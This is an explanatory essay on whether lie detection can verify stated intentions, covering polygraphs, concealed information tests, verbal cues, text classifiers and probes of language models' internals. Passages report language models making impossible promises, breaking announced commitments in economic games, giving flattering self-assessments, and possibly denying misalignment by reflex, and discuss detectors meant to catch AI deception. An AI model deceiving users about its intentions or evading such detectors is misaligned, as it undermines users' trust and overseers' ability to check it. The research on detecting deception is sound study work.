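# Whether lie detection could verify what a person or an AI says it intends

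## What verifying a stated intention requires

Lie detection is the attempt to tell, from signals that accompany a statement, whether the speaker believes it. The signals may be bodily changes, such as in heart rate, or the speaker's choice of words. With a language model, an AI system that writes text, they may also be the numbers the model computes as it writes. Police and security agencies mostly ask the people they test about the past. A less familiar use would be to check a stated intention, meaning what a speaker says it will do.

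Company directors made a statement of that kind in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1885. Their prospectus asked the public for a loan to finish alterations to the company's buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish. The directors in fact wanted the money to pay pressing debts. Edgington, who had lent money partly because of the stated purposes, sued them for deceit. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern and much smaller example, in which a chatbot answers "I will remind you tomorrow", although it will not run again until the user next writes.

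Both listeners had reason to want a check when the statement was made, and lie-detection software seems to offer one. *False Impressions* (Futurism) quotes researchers who say that language-processing programs already detect lies in text at better than chance, while polygraphs are noisy and eye-tracking is expensive. For AI systems, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) proposes detectors that examine a model's internals, so that the model cannot simply deceive its evaluators. Neither source deals specifically with promises, and applying these methods to promises takes more than a good detector.

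### Lying, deceiving and being sincere

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional one, on which a person lies by making a statement to someone else that she believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it is true. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the man turns out to be in the cemetery. By this definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true, and someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied.

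Whether lying requires an intent to deceive is disputed. Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, notes that several philosophers have argued that it does not. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, also leave out this intent and count a model as lying when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, the model lies only if it still believes otherwise; it may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex. Definitions with and without the intent to deceive all require the speaker to believe the statement is false, and this belief is what a lie detector tries to detect. A lie detector here means any procedure that takes a statement, with signals from its speaker, and scores how likely the statement is to be a lie.

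Deception, as distinct from lying, means causing or sustaining a false belief on purpose or, for a system that may not have purposes, in service of a goal. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it deceives nobody. A person can also deceive by saying something true, or without stating anything, for example by packing a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty.

A speaker is sincere when what they say matches what they believe or intend at that moment. Verifying a claim means checking it in a way that justifies high confidence without relying on the claimant's word.

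### A claim about the future

A statement of intention, such as "I will do this", is false if the speaker does not intend the act when speaking, whatever happens later. In Edgington, counsel for the directors argued that the prospectus stated only an intention, and that failing to carry it out could not make them liable. Lord Justice Cotton agreed that the prospectus stated an intention but held that this was still a statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen explained that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of ...", though very difficult to prove.

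Statements about past acts are easier to prove than statements about future ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, gives "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" as a typical question in a criminal investigation. A witness or a recording may eventually settle whether the suspect did. Investigators can also use a concealed information test, in which an examiner presents several versions of a detail, such as the burglar's point of entry, and looks for a stronger bodily response to the correct one. The examiner must already know the details. A future act has none yet, although a plan for it may. Employers who screen job applicants with a polygraph want to predict future conduct, but they ask about earlier conduct, which the National Research Council points out may be quite unlike what they want to predict.

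Waiting to see what a speaker does may not settle whether the stated intention was sincere. A person may promise insincerely and then find it convenient to keep the promise, much as Sartre's prisoner told the truth by accident, or may promise sincerely and fail to follow through. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed nine language models in simple economic games, assigned each model a publicly announced action, and counted a lie whenever the model then did something else, which happened in about 56.6% of scenarios. This figure measures how readily models depart from a commitment. It cannot show whether a model was insincere when the commitment was made, because the researchers chose the commitment for it.

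So a lie detector applied to a promise can only assess the speaker's present state of mind. The judges in 1885 had to infer the directors' state of mind from their open discussion of the company's debts at board meetings and their admissions under cross-examination. Lord Justice Fry found that the directors knew the statement of purposes was false, which makes it a lie under the definitions above. Bowen would "not say knowingly" and found only recklessness, which was enough for liability in deceit but may not be enough for a lie.

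### The five steps

For a detector to replace that kind of inquiry, five things have to hold:

1. The speaker has a definite intention and knows what it is.
2. Stating a different intention leaves some sign, in the body, the words or the model's computations.
3. The detector reads that sign, and not something else that tends to accompany it.
4. The resulting score is strong enough to justify a judgement about this statement.
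5. The intention lasts until the time for action.

If the first four requirements hold, the speaker's sincerity can be tested. Someone who wants to rely on the promise also needs the fifth to hold. If each requirement had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

Verifying a stated intention requires that the speaker have an intention and know what it is. People often meet this condition easily, though many make promises before they have made up their minds. Whether language models meet it is a serious question. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models from six laboratories behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back; Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do so 0% of the time,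 whatever the subject. Across all nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. A questioning method that let models admit to bad behaviour deniably revealed no hidden knowledge, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge more than that they concealed it, although they gave more flattering answers when the question named them as the subject.

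These are forecasts, not promises, and a model might keep to an announced plan better than it forecasts its own habits. There is also evidence that models have something for a detector to find. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that an observer can predict their choices by attributing beliefs to them. However, the experiments tested single decisions, and keeping a promise requires a model to act later on what it said earlier.

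A false promise like the chatbot's reminder can come from a speaker with no belief that contradicts it. Tang and colleagues asked models for things such as reminders and callbacks, without giving them tools or telling them whether they would run again. Four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already in 45.9% of responses; a frontier model did so in 4.4%. Telling the small models the facts about their runtime nearly halved their failures. Many of the false promises therefore probably came from models that had no contrary belief. A perfect lie detector would have passed those promises, but checking the software's configuration would have caught them.

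Lie detection relies on indirect signs of lying. The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. According to the National Research Council, its practitioners claim only that certain responses are stronger during deception, perhaps because the liar fears discovery. FAR.AI's Deception Team makes a similar assumption about AI models. A model that deceives strategically must keep its story consistent across many situations, so it probably has to represent the truth it conceals. The team acknowledges that a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, which might not require representing the truth.

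Even where a sign of deception exists, a detector may respond to something else. Some patients' blood pressure rises merely because a doctor is measuring it. The National Research Council raises the same worry about polygraph examinations, where an honest person facing a hostile examiner may respond much as a liar would. Similarly, a detector used on an AI model might respond to role-play or an unusual topic.

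A lie detector cannot check the last requirement, because it concerns what happens after the test. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) cites online conversations in which some people agreed to donate money and then gave less or nothing. It also cites an experiment by Chen and Houser in which observers could tell promises from empty talk but could not reliably tell which promises the speakers later kept.

### Measuring a detector

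Most lie detectors produce a score. The user picks a threshold and flags every statement that scores above it. Suppose that 100 people each make a promise, that 20 of the promises are lies, and that at some threshold an imaginary detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged as a lie | Passed as honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest statements | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it wrongly flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements passed, which gives (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. Plain accuracy would be 88%, but a detector that passed every statement would still score 80% because 80 of the 100 statements are honest. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same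 as chance.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a stricter setting, the same detector might flag 10 of the lies and only 2 of the honest statements, for a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of 2.5% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.74. That setting may be better where false accusations do serious harm. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for three of their four detectors so that each would flag 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests.

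AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so it does not depend on a threshold. The table's 20 lies and 80 honest statements make 1,600 pairs. If the lie has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Chance is again 0.5. The National Research Council used this kind of measure for the polygraph, and summarised 52 sets of laboratory data with curves whose accuracy values were 0.81 and 0.91. A high AUROC does not guarantee useful verdicts. With a badly placed threshold, the detector in the example could flag one lie and no honest statements, which would reduce its balanced accuracy to 0.525 but leave its AUROC at 0.90.

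### The strong hope and the weak hope

How good these numbers need to be depends on what the detector is for, and Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes. The weak hope is that a lie detector can serve as one auditing tool among many. A moderate signal is enough for this, even if the detector responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, because other evidence will be weighed with it. The strong hope is that detectors can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. Their example is claiming, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

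There are arguments for testing either whether a model has a harmful goal or whether it believes what it says about its goals. Harm is what matters in the end, and a model could have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Even the best possible lie detector would then find nothing. On the other hand, the most dangerous plans may need a model that knows its goal and pursues it on many separate occasions. In that case, evidence about the model's beliefs could reveal more than a single suspicious act would, since the act might have been a mistake.

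Verifying a stated intention requires the strong hope to be true: the detector must justify high confidence without the speaker's word. A signal that only gives an auditor reason to look further does not meet that standard. People tend to judge a lie detector by the lies it catches, but verification depends on how many of the statements it passes are true. In the table, the imaginary detector passed 76 statements, of which 4, or about 5%, were lies. That share would be higher in a group with more liars.

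The calculation was easy because the example specified the right answers. Cooney and colleagues write that, for a real model, claims about belief "cannot be verified directly" and must be supported by the detector's measured rate of missed lies, along with assumptions about how well that rate carries over from testing to actual use. Measuring the rate requires statements that researchers know to be lies. To know that, they must first establish that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection, so their test cases tend to be lies that some method can detect. Researchers who study people can obtain known lies more easily, because they can ask a volunteer to form one intention and state another.

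## Signs of lying in the body, face and words

Most of the lies psychologists have collected from volunteers concern past acts, opinions or feelings about other people, so they are relevant to false promises only if lying leaves similar signs whatever the lie is about. They are still the best place to start, because they show whether lying leaves any readable sign.

### What a listener can notice

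*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, with no training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

Psychologists call this tendency to believe speakers truth bias. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) explain in *Deceptively simple* that it makes percentages hard to compare, because most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. If only one statement in five were a lie, listeners who judged as before would be right about 58% of the time without being any better at spotting lies. If four in five were lies, they would be right about 50% of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data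 with this problem in mind. It starts from truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it.

Few people, if any, are much better than average at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis of individual judges in which the best scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest judge would have scored by guessing. Experienced judges had no advantage.

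Hartwig and Bond (2011) discuss two common explanations for these results in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* Listeners may look for the wrong things, or liars may show very few signs of lying. People do share a stereotype of the liar, and Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere expect liars to avoid eye contact. But better-informed listeners might not do much better. In theory, fear of discovery and the effort of inventing a story should affect a liar's voice and behaviour, but when DePaulo and colleagues surveyed research on 158 possible cues, they found that most had no connection with lying. A few did, including the pitch of the voice and the length of the answer. Wright and colleagues consider even these almost useless for detection, because they vary so much between people, and within one person who is telling the truth.

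Some training programmes teach people to detect lies by watching the face. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that microexpressions, involuntary expressions lasting a fraction of a second, reveal emotions that a person is trying to hide. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the US Transportation Security Administration included them among 94 criteria for identifying suspicious airline passengers, in a programme that cost $900 million between 2007 and 2013. The article finds no evidence that such training works. Even someone who could reliably recognise fear in a passenger's face would not know its cause, and many honest people are afraid of flying.

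One objection to all this research is that laboratory lies are too easy, because the experimenter has asked for them and little happens to a volunteer who fails to convince. Wright and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which smiling was the only cue that changed when liars acted without the experimenter's permission. A broader analysis by Hartwig and Bond (2014), described in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), found that lies were about equally detectable whether or not the speakers were students, whether or not they had a strong motive, and whether they spoke about facts or feelings. This makes it less likely that listeners would do much better with promises.

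The speaker's skill may matter more than the listener's. Wright and colleagues put 51 adults into small groups and offered £50 prizes for the most credible speaker and the most accurate judge. Participants first recorded their opinions on subjects such as smoking bans. On each turn, one participant spent about 20 seconds defending either their real opinion or its opposite, as instructed by a card, and the others judged whether the speaker was lying. People who lied well also tended to detect lies well. An average accuracy figure can therefore hide a group of good liars who are rarely caught, and their promises may be the ones that most need checking.

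### The polygraph

As a person answers yes-or-no questions, the polygraph records changes in the body that a listener mostly cannot see, such as the rise in skin conductance that comes with sweating. Some people's bodies react more strongly than others', so the size of a single reaction means little. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to relevant questions (those about the matter under investigation) with their reactions to other questions.

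The oldest polygraph format compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to trivial questions, such as "Is today Monday?" Even an innocent suspect has good reason to react more to a question about a bank robbery. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist, led the introduction of mandatory polygraph testing for sex offenders in Britain, but even he says in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate, that examiners should not use this format.

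The comparison-question test, now the most common format, gives innocent people other questions to worry about besides those about the case. The examiner first goes through the questions in an interview and tries to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie. The National Research Council notes that examiners often demonstrate this by having the examinee lie about something unimportant, and that they sometimes deceive the examinee in doing so. The comparison questions are about common misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Aldert Vrij, the psychologist who debated Grubin, explains that the examiner gets a denial by letting the examinee think an admission would make them a suspect in the main case. In another version, the examiner tells the examinee to lie in answer to the comparison questions.

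The test itself usually includes three relevant questions and three comparison questions. A guilty person lies in answer to both kinds, but the relevant questions are more threatening and should produce stronger reactions. An innocent person lies only in answer to the comparison questions and should react more strongly to those. The examiner scores the differences and judges the person deceptive or truthful, or reports the result as inconclusive if the differences are small.

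The test depends on an innocent person finding a small lie more troubling than a truthful answer to a serious accusation. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist, who might react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about taking someone else's property. A person who has suffered from a false accusation, or who senses that the examiner has already decided, may fear being disbelieved as much as a liar fears discovery. According to Vrij, research shows that examiners who expect guilt emphasize the relevant questions more, which makes the examinee more likely to fail.

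George Maschke says this kind of failure ended his prospects at the FBI. Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* reports that he had held a security clearance for more than 11 years when he took the FBI's test in 1995. By his account, he told the truth, but the examiner said the machine indicated deception about classified information and foreign contacts. One man's account cannot establish an error rate, but the article also gives figures from William Iacono, a psychologist and prominent critic of the polygraph. By his figures, the test identifies 75% of guilty people but correctly judges only about 57% of truthful ones. That would be a balanced accuracy of 0.66, with most of the errors made on innocent people.

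The National Research Council's own figures were higher. Its committee found 57 usable studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as mock crimes. The median accuracy, on an index equivalent to AUROC, was 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets and 0.89 across seven from real cases. At thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents could separate lies from truths "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to defeat them.

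The committee also thought accuracy in practice was lower than these figures. Laboratory tests take place under controlled conditions, soon after a simple event. In real cases, researchers often rely on a confession to establish the truth, and a suspect who fails the test is more likely to face the questioning that leads to one. A liar who passes may never confess, so the mistake may never enter the data. In the debate, Grubin says the committee reported accuracy of 80 to 90%, but the committee had specifically warned that its index was not the percentage of correct verdicts.

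Researchers still disagree about how far to trust these results. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed the later research and found that its quality had changed little and that the committee's conclusions still stood. Honts and colleagues gathered 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between guilt and the examiner's verdict, where 1 would be perfect and an inconclusive verdict counted as halfway between the other two. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, equal error rates for both and no inconclusive verdicts, this would mean that about 85% of verdicts were correct. The test was also more accurate when examinees were more motivated, which is evidence against the view that laboratory studies overstate its accuracy.

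That is a reasonable point in the polygraph's favour, but it does not solve the problem of how to establish the truth in real cases. Honts and colleagues also included studies whose methods earlier reviewers had considered substandard, and one of the three researchers worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests. The two sides disagree more about whether the results apply elsewhere than about what the studies measured.

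The National Research Council called the polygraph's theoretical rationale "quite weak" and found no serious effort to establish that the test measures deception. Some examiners attribute a liar's reaction to fear of punishment, while others think the question revives an emotion attached to the crime. However, an honest person who expects a false accusation may also fear punishment, and an innocent witness may have strong emotions about the crime. Grubin replies that a theory exists, based on mental effort and on how much a question matters to the person, but a false accusation can also matter a great deal to someone who is innocent.

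The lack of a theory is a particular problem for testing promises. Without one, accuracy figures apply only to people and situations like those in the experiments. A test that catches students who have stolen an envelope might work on a borrower who says he will repay a loan, but nobody can infer this from the students' results. Similarly, the committee judged that accuracy was almost certainly lower in security screening, where examiners have no specific incident to ask about, than in criminal investigations.

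### Testing for knowledge

The concealed information test avoids some of these difficulties because it tries to detect recognition rather than lying. It relies on the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or personally significant, such as hearing one's own name across a noisy room. In the test, a thief who knows that the stolen sum was $30 should react more to that amount than to $10, $20, $40 or $50, perhaps even without answering.

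If a question has five options, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. With five such questions, the chance of doing so every time is (1/5)⁵, or about 0.03%. This assumes that the options are equally striking to someone who knows nothing about the crime, which may not be true. The National Research Council describes a murder with a nickel-plated revolver and an innocent suspect who owns an unregistered pistol. He might react strongly to several questions about handguns.

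*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes the first of two influential experiments by the psychologist David Lykken, in which skin conductance identified 88% of volunteers who had committed a mock crime and falsely implicated none of the innocent. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a later meta-analysis that found an average true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 4%. The National Research Council's comparison was less favourable. It found a median accuracy index of 0.88 for concealed information tests and 0.85 for comparison-question tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

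Some signals are more dependable than others. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* found no significant difference in breathing between trials in which its 28 participants were hiding knowledge and trials in which they had none to hide. Skin conductance did differ, but only 19 participants gave usable readings for it.

Vrij considers this the best polygraph test available, but investigators can seldom use it because they need details that the culprit noticed and remembers and that no innocent suspect has learned. Even in Japan, the only country that uses it widely, examiners conduct about 5,000 tests a year, while police investigated more than 817,000 criminal acts in 2018, according to Honts and colleagues. They favour the comparison-question test, and they also cite field data in which the test Vrij prefers missed many guilty people.

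A plan can supply such details before anything has happened. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, told some of their 81 participants where an imaginary terrorist attack would take place. All of them then watched a dot move across a map. As it passed the target, the informed participants' breathing became shallower or slower and their skin conductance rose, while the others showed no such change. The experiment detected knowledge of a plan, not an intention to carry it out, so a police officer who had learned the location from an informant would presumably react too. The method is also little use when a person makes a promise with no plan behind it, because there is no hidden detail to recognise.

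### Eyes and brain

Much of the research on eyes and brains uses the same design but measures different things. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* uses blinks, pupil size and response times to test whether a person recognizes critical information, not whether they are lying. Pupils also respond to light and mental effort, so a raw change in pupil size is as ambiguous as a raised pulse.

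Electrodes on the scalp can measure the P300, a change in voltage that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something significant. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, had 20 people commit a mock crime and tested them a week later. Skin conductance responded more to the crime's central details than to its peripheral ones, while the P300 depended less on how deeply a person had processed the detail. The P300 may therefore add useful evidence to skin conductance when a suspect paid little attention at the scene. But it measures recognition, and the suspect may have an innocent reason to recognise the item.

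Brain imaging is a more direct attempt to detect lying itself. Wright and colleagues describe several promising studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow, to identify patterns of brain activity during deception. They also report fierce debate about the method's accuracy and usefulness. In 2003 the National Research Council found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph, and Grubin says this is still true of polygraph tests about a single issue. Some people can learn to alter their results on a polygraph or in a brain scanner.

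### Software that reads words

A liar's choice of words may differ from an honest speaker's, so even a transcript, which doesn't record pulse or facial expression, may contain signs of lying. Someone who pretends to like a colleague, for example, may praise him less warmly than a real friend would. A text classifier is a program that learns such differences from examples.

To train a classifier, researchers collect statements labelled as lies or truths and convert each into a list of numbers. These may be word counts, adjusted to emphasise distinctive words, or activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes the statement. A common method, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, *s*, into the probability that the statement is a lie, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Training adjusts the weights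 until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the classifier on statements not used in training, preferably from new speakers, so that it cannot succeed by recognising someone's style.

The classifier will use whatever separates the lies from the truths in its training examples, which may be specific to their topic rather than common to lying in general.

An unreviewed blog post of August 2026 by philosophybear analyses the Miami University Deception Detection Database, in which 80 people each spoke about someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. People who watched the videos correctly judged whether the speaker was lying 51.8% of the time. The blogger fed transcripts to Ministral-3-8B, a fairly small language model, and trained one classifier on the model's activations for positive statements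 and another on those for negative statements. Together, the classifiers correctly classified 238 of 318 statements (74.8%), but misclassified about a quarter of the honest statements as lies.

Accuracy rose when the classifier had more to compare. When given a lie and a truth from the same speaker, either both positive or both negative, it picked out the lie in 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%). When it also had the speaker's other two statements, labelled as true or false, it was right in 94.3% of pairs. The author calls this last result provisional because the extra statements might have given away the answer. The improvement suggests that new speakers are hard to judge because differences in how people talk can hide the difference between one person's lies and truths.

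Changing the topic reduced accuracy even more. A classifier trained only on positive statements did significantly worse than chance on negative ones, and vice versa. Honest praise was warmer than false praise, but honest criticism was harsher than false criticism, so a classifier that has learned to treat a lack of warmth as a sign of lying will tend to flag honest criticism and pass false criticism. The blogger concludes that the method probably detects hidden feelings about a person rather than dishonesty. Keeping to a single subject probably also made the task easier. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies scored 67.3% on the Miami statements, but 55% when the blogger repeated the analysis on another collection of lies. The blogger attributes the difference to the Miami speakers all describing their feelings about a person, which left less unrelated variation to obscure the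 signs of lying.

The more accurate versions probably could not check a promise, because they would need earlier promises by the same person, some known to be sincere and others known to be insincere.

### Language models as judges

A user with no labelled examples could ask a language model whether someone is lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested this in 12 studies with gemini-1.5-flash, a Google model released in 2024. They varied the length and medium of the statements, the proportion of lies and the persona they assigned to the model. Its best result was 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends.

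Michigan State University (2025), where Markowitz works, says that the studies involved more than 19,000 AI participants. These were all the same model given different personas, so the large number is little evidence of how other models would perform. *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, from Neuroscience News, reports that the model was much less accurate than people overall and more likely to call statements lies. People tend to trust too much, but if they relied on the model, they would risk making false accusations instead.

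Newer models may do better. The same blogger asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger and more recent model, to judge the Miami pairs, and it was right about 110 of 159 (69.2%). This task was easier than Markowitz and Levine's because every pair contained exactly one lie. The classifier trained on the activations of the much smaller Ministral model scored 87.4%. It had learned from labelled examples and ChatGPT had not, which may account for much of the gap. Even so, Ministral's activations held information about the speakers that ChatGPT, a far more capable model, did not or could not use in its verdicts.

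## Experiments on false statements of intent

Psychologists tested lies about the past long before they tested lies about plans. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2017), in *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?*, date the first experiment on lies about plans to 2011. They call a stated intention true if it is sincere and false if it is not. Much of the interest came from airport and border security, where an officer who could recognise a false account of a journey might prevent an attack. The same skill would help anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise.

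### Stopping people before they act

In the usual experiment, half the participants plan something harmless, while the other half plan a pretend crime and an innocent cover story. They typically have ten minutes to prepare. Before they can carry out the plan, someone working with the researchers stops them and asks what they were about to do. Truth-tellers describe their real plan, and liars give the cover story. The researchers know which statements are false because they assigned the plans.

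*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) reports an experiment at Maastricht University. Truth-tellers prepared to install a presentation program on a university computer and make a presentation about their ideal field trip. Liars prepared to install a virus and to say, if asked, that they were there to make the presentation. After each participant had sat down at a computer, but before they plugged in the USB stick, someone posing as an IT employee took them to a private room and asked five questions about what they intended to do and five about how they had planned it.

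Other researchers use plans people already have. They ask travellers about their trip, or people at home about their weekend, and tell half of them to describe a false plan. The truth-tellers describe their own intentions, but the liars still lie only because a researcher asked them to.

A liar in the mock-crime design is hiding a second plan that they intend to carry out. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan may have no other plan to hide. Experiments in which liars simply claim they will do something they don't intend to do are therefore closer to a false promise.

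### Why a real plan might sound different

The main hypothesis is that people imagine their real plans in more detail than their false ones. Psychologists call the ability to picture a specific event in one's own future "episodic future thought". People assemble these scenes from pieces of memory, so someone going to a library might picture the entrance, the stairs and the right shelf. Someone who doesn't intend to go has less reason to picture any of this, and should have less to say when questioned. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* (Fenn, McGuire and colleagues, 2015) cites two experiments that support the first part of this argument. In them, truth-tellers were more likely than liars to report forming a mental image while planning.

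Cues to lying are probably weaker for intentions than for past events. An honest person can remember what they saw and heard last weekend but has to imagine next weekend, as a liar does. Bogaard and colleagues note that people give fewer details about intentions than about past activities, so a liar needs less detail to sound honest. Fenn and colleagues argue that because imagining the future takes mental effort, honest speakers may also show the signs of strain that observers associate with lying.

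Calderon and colleagues tested whether people think about true and false plans differently. They drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about unlikely events more abstractly. A speaker who does not intend an act should consider it unlikely, and so think of it more abstractly. In the first experiment, 125 people watched a video of someone building a cardboard toy car and pressed a key whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Truth-tellers expected to build the car themselves. Liars had to convince another person that they would build it, although the researchers had told them they would not. Truth-tellers divided the video into 12.9 actions on average and liars into 12.5, a difference that chance could easily explain.

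In the second experiment, 59 people chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of tasks, such as "turn key" and "secure object" for locking a cabinet. Their choices hardly depended on whether they were going to perform the task. Across both experiments, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, compared with about 0.48 suggested by earlier research on the theory. The liars had no secret plan, so the result is particularly relevant to promises. However, the tasks were very simple, and the researchers suggest that a difference might appear with complicated or unfamiliar plans.

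### What people say about their plans

People may describe true and false plans differently even if they think about them in similar ways. Bogaard and colleagues list 13 earlier experiments, 12 of which compared the amount of detail in true and false statements. Six of those 12 found no difference. In three, liars gave less detail, at least in answer to some questions. In two, they gave more, and in one, whether they gave more or less depended on the question. Two of the 13 experiments also measured plausibility, one with airport passengers and one with military and police officers, and the liars' accounts were less plausible in both.

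Unexpected questions produced some of the more promising results. Liars tend to rehearse what they will say about their goal but may not have prepared an account of how they planned it. In one mock-crime experiment with 70 people, liars and truth-tellers described their intentions in equal detail, but liars gave much less detail about their planning. In another experiment, 232 people were questioned after planning together in pairs or groups of four, and the liars' stories agreed less with one another when the questions were unexpected.

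The virus experiment used the same approach and did not find the expected difference. Bogaard and colleagues analysed interviews with 75 students, who confirmed that they had found the planning questions less expected and harder to answer. Liars gave an average of 7.1 details in reply to those questions and truth-tellers gave 5.2. For the expected questions, the averages were 4.5 and 3.1. These differences were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but they ran opposite to the hypothesis that liars would give less detail. The two groups' answers were about equally plausible.

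Researchers have repeated one experiment in this field as closely as possible, which is called a direct replication. In the original, 84 passengers on a ferry from Portsmouth to Caen told the truth or lied about their trip. When asked for their timetable, truth-tellers mentioned specific times more often than liars did, by 0.54 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, that would give an AUROC of about 0.65, which is better than chance but far too low to judge an individual passenger. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, put the same question to 79 passengers on a Dutch ferry. There, liars mentioned specific times slightly more often, by 0.14 standard deviations, and the data were 3.57 times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. Liars also gave more details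 about places.

Asking for more information does not seem to make lies about intentions easier to detect. Kleinberg, Nahari and colleagues (2017), in *An investigation on the detectability of deceptive intent about flying*, asked 222 people to lie or tell the truth about travel plans, and told some of them to be as specific as possible. According to Bogaard and colleagues, this instruction produced longer answers but no difference in detail between lies and truths.

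Software might find a pattern in word use that a simple count of details misses. For *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) recruited 292 people online. About half wrote about the coming weekend and the rest about the previous one. Truth-tellers described a real activity, while liars described one the researchers had assigned. Everyone first read a model statement, a long, detailed account of an unrelated event, which the researchers hoped would encourage truth-tellers to add details that liars could not match. A program then measured how often each writer used words from each of 92 categories, and the researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the statements.

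The classifier was right about 80.65% of the remaining statements about the coming weekend, but there were only about 31 of them, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 63% to 93%. The liars had also received more specific instructions, such as to describe going to a festival "in a big city with a friend", so the classifier may have learned to recognise the instructions.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 385 new people and identical instructions for both groups. The original classifier was right about 61% of the time, or 63% among people who had read the model statement. Reading the model statement made people's own statements longer but did not reliably make their lies easier to detect. The classifier had some predictive value for new people, but anyone relying on it would have misjudged more than a third of them.

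Liars in both experiments named more people and places than truth-tellers, although the theory predicts the reverse. They may have prepared too thoroughly, or realised that nobody could easily check details of something that had not happened yet. In the first experiment, human judges also found that truthful statements contained more information about how the activity was or would be done. This is one of the more consistent findings. An earlier study found that true plans contained more about how and false plans more about why. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern, in which true intentions were more concrete and contained more references to time and place, while false ones were wordier and contained slightly more mentions of people.

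Another airport study, cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, found fewer verifiable details in false plans than in true ones. Such details can be more useful than any pattern in the wording because an officer can check them, for example by calling a hotel to confirm a booking.

### Observers and interviewers

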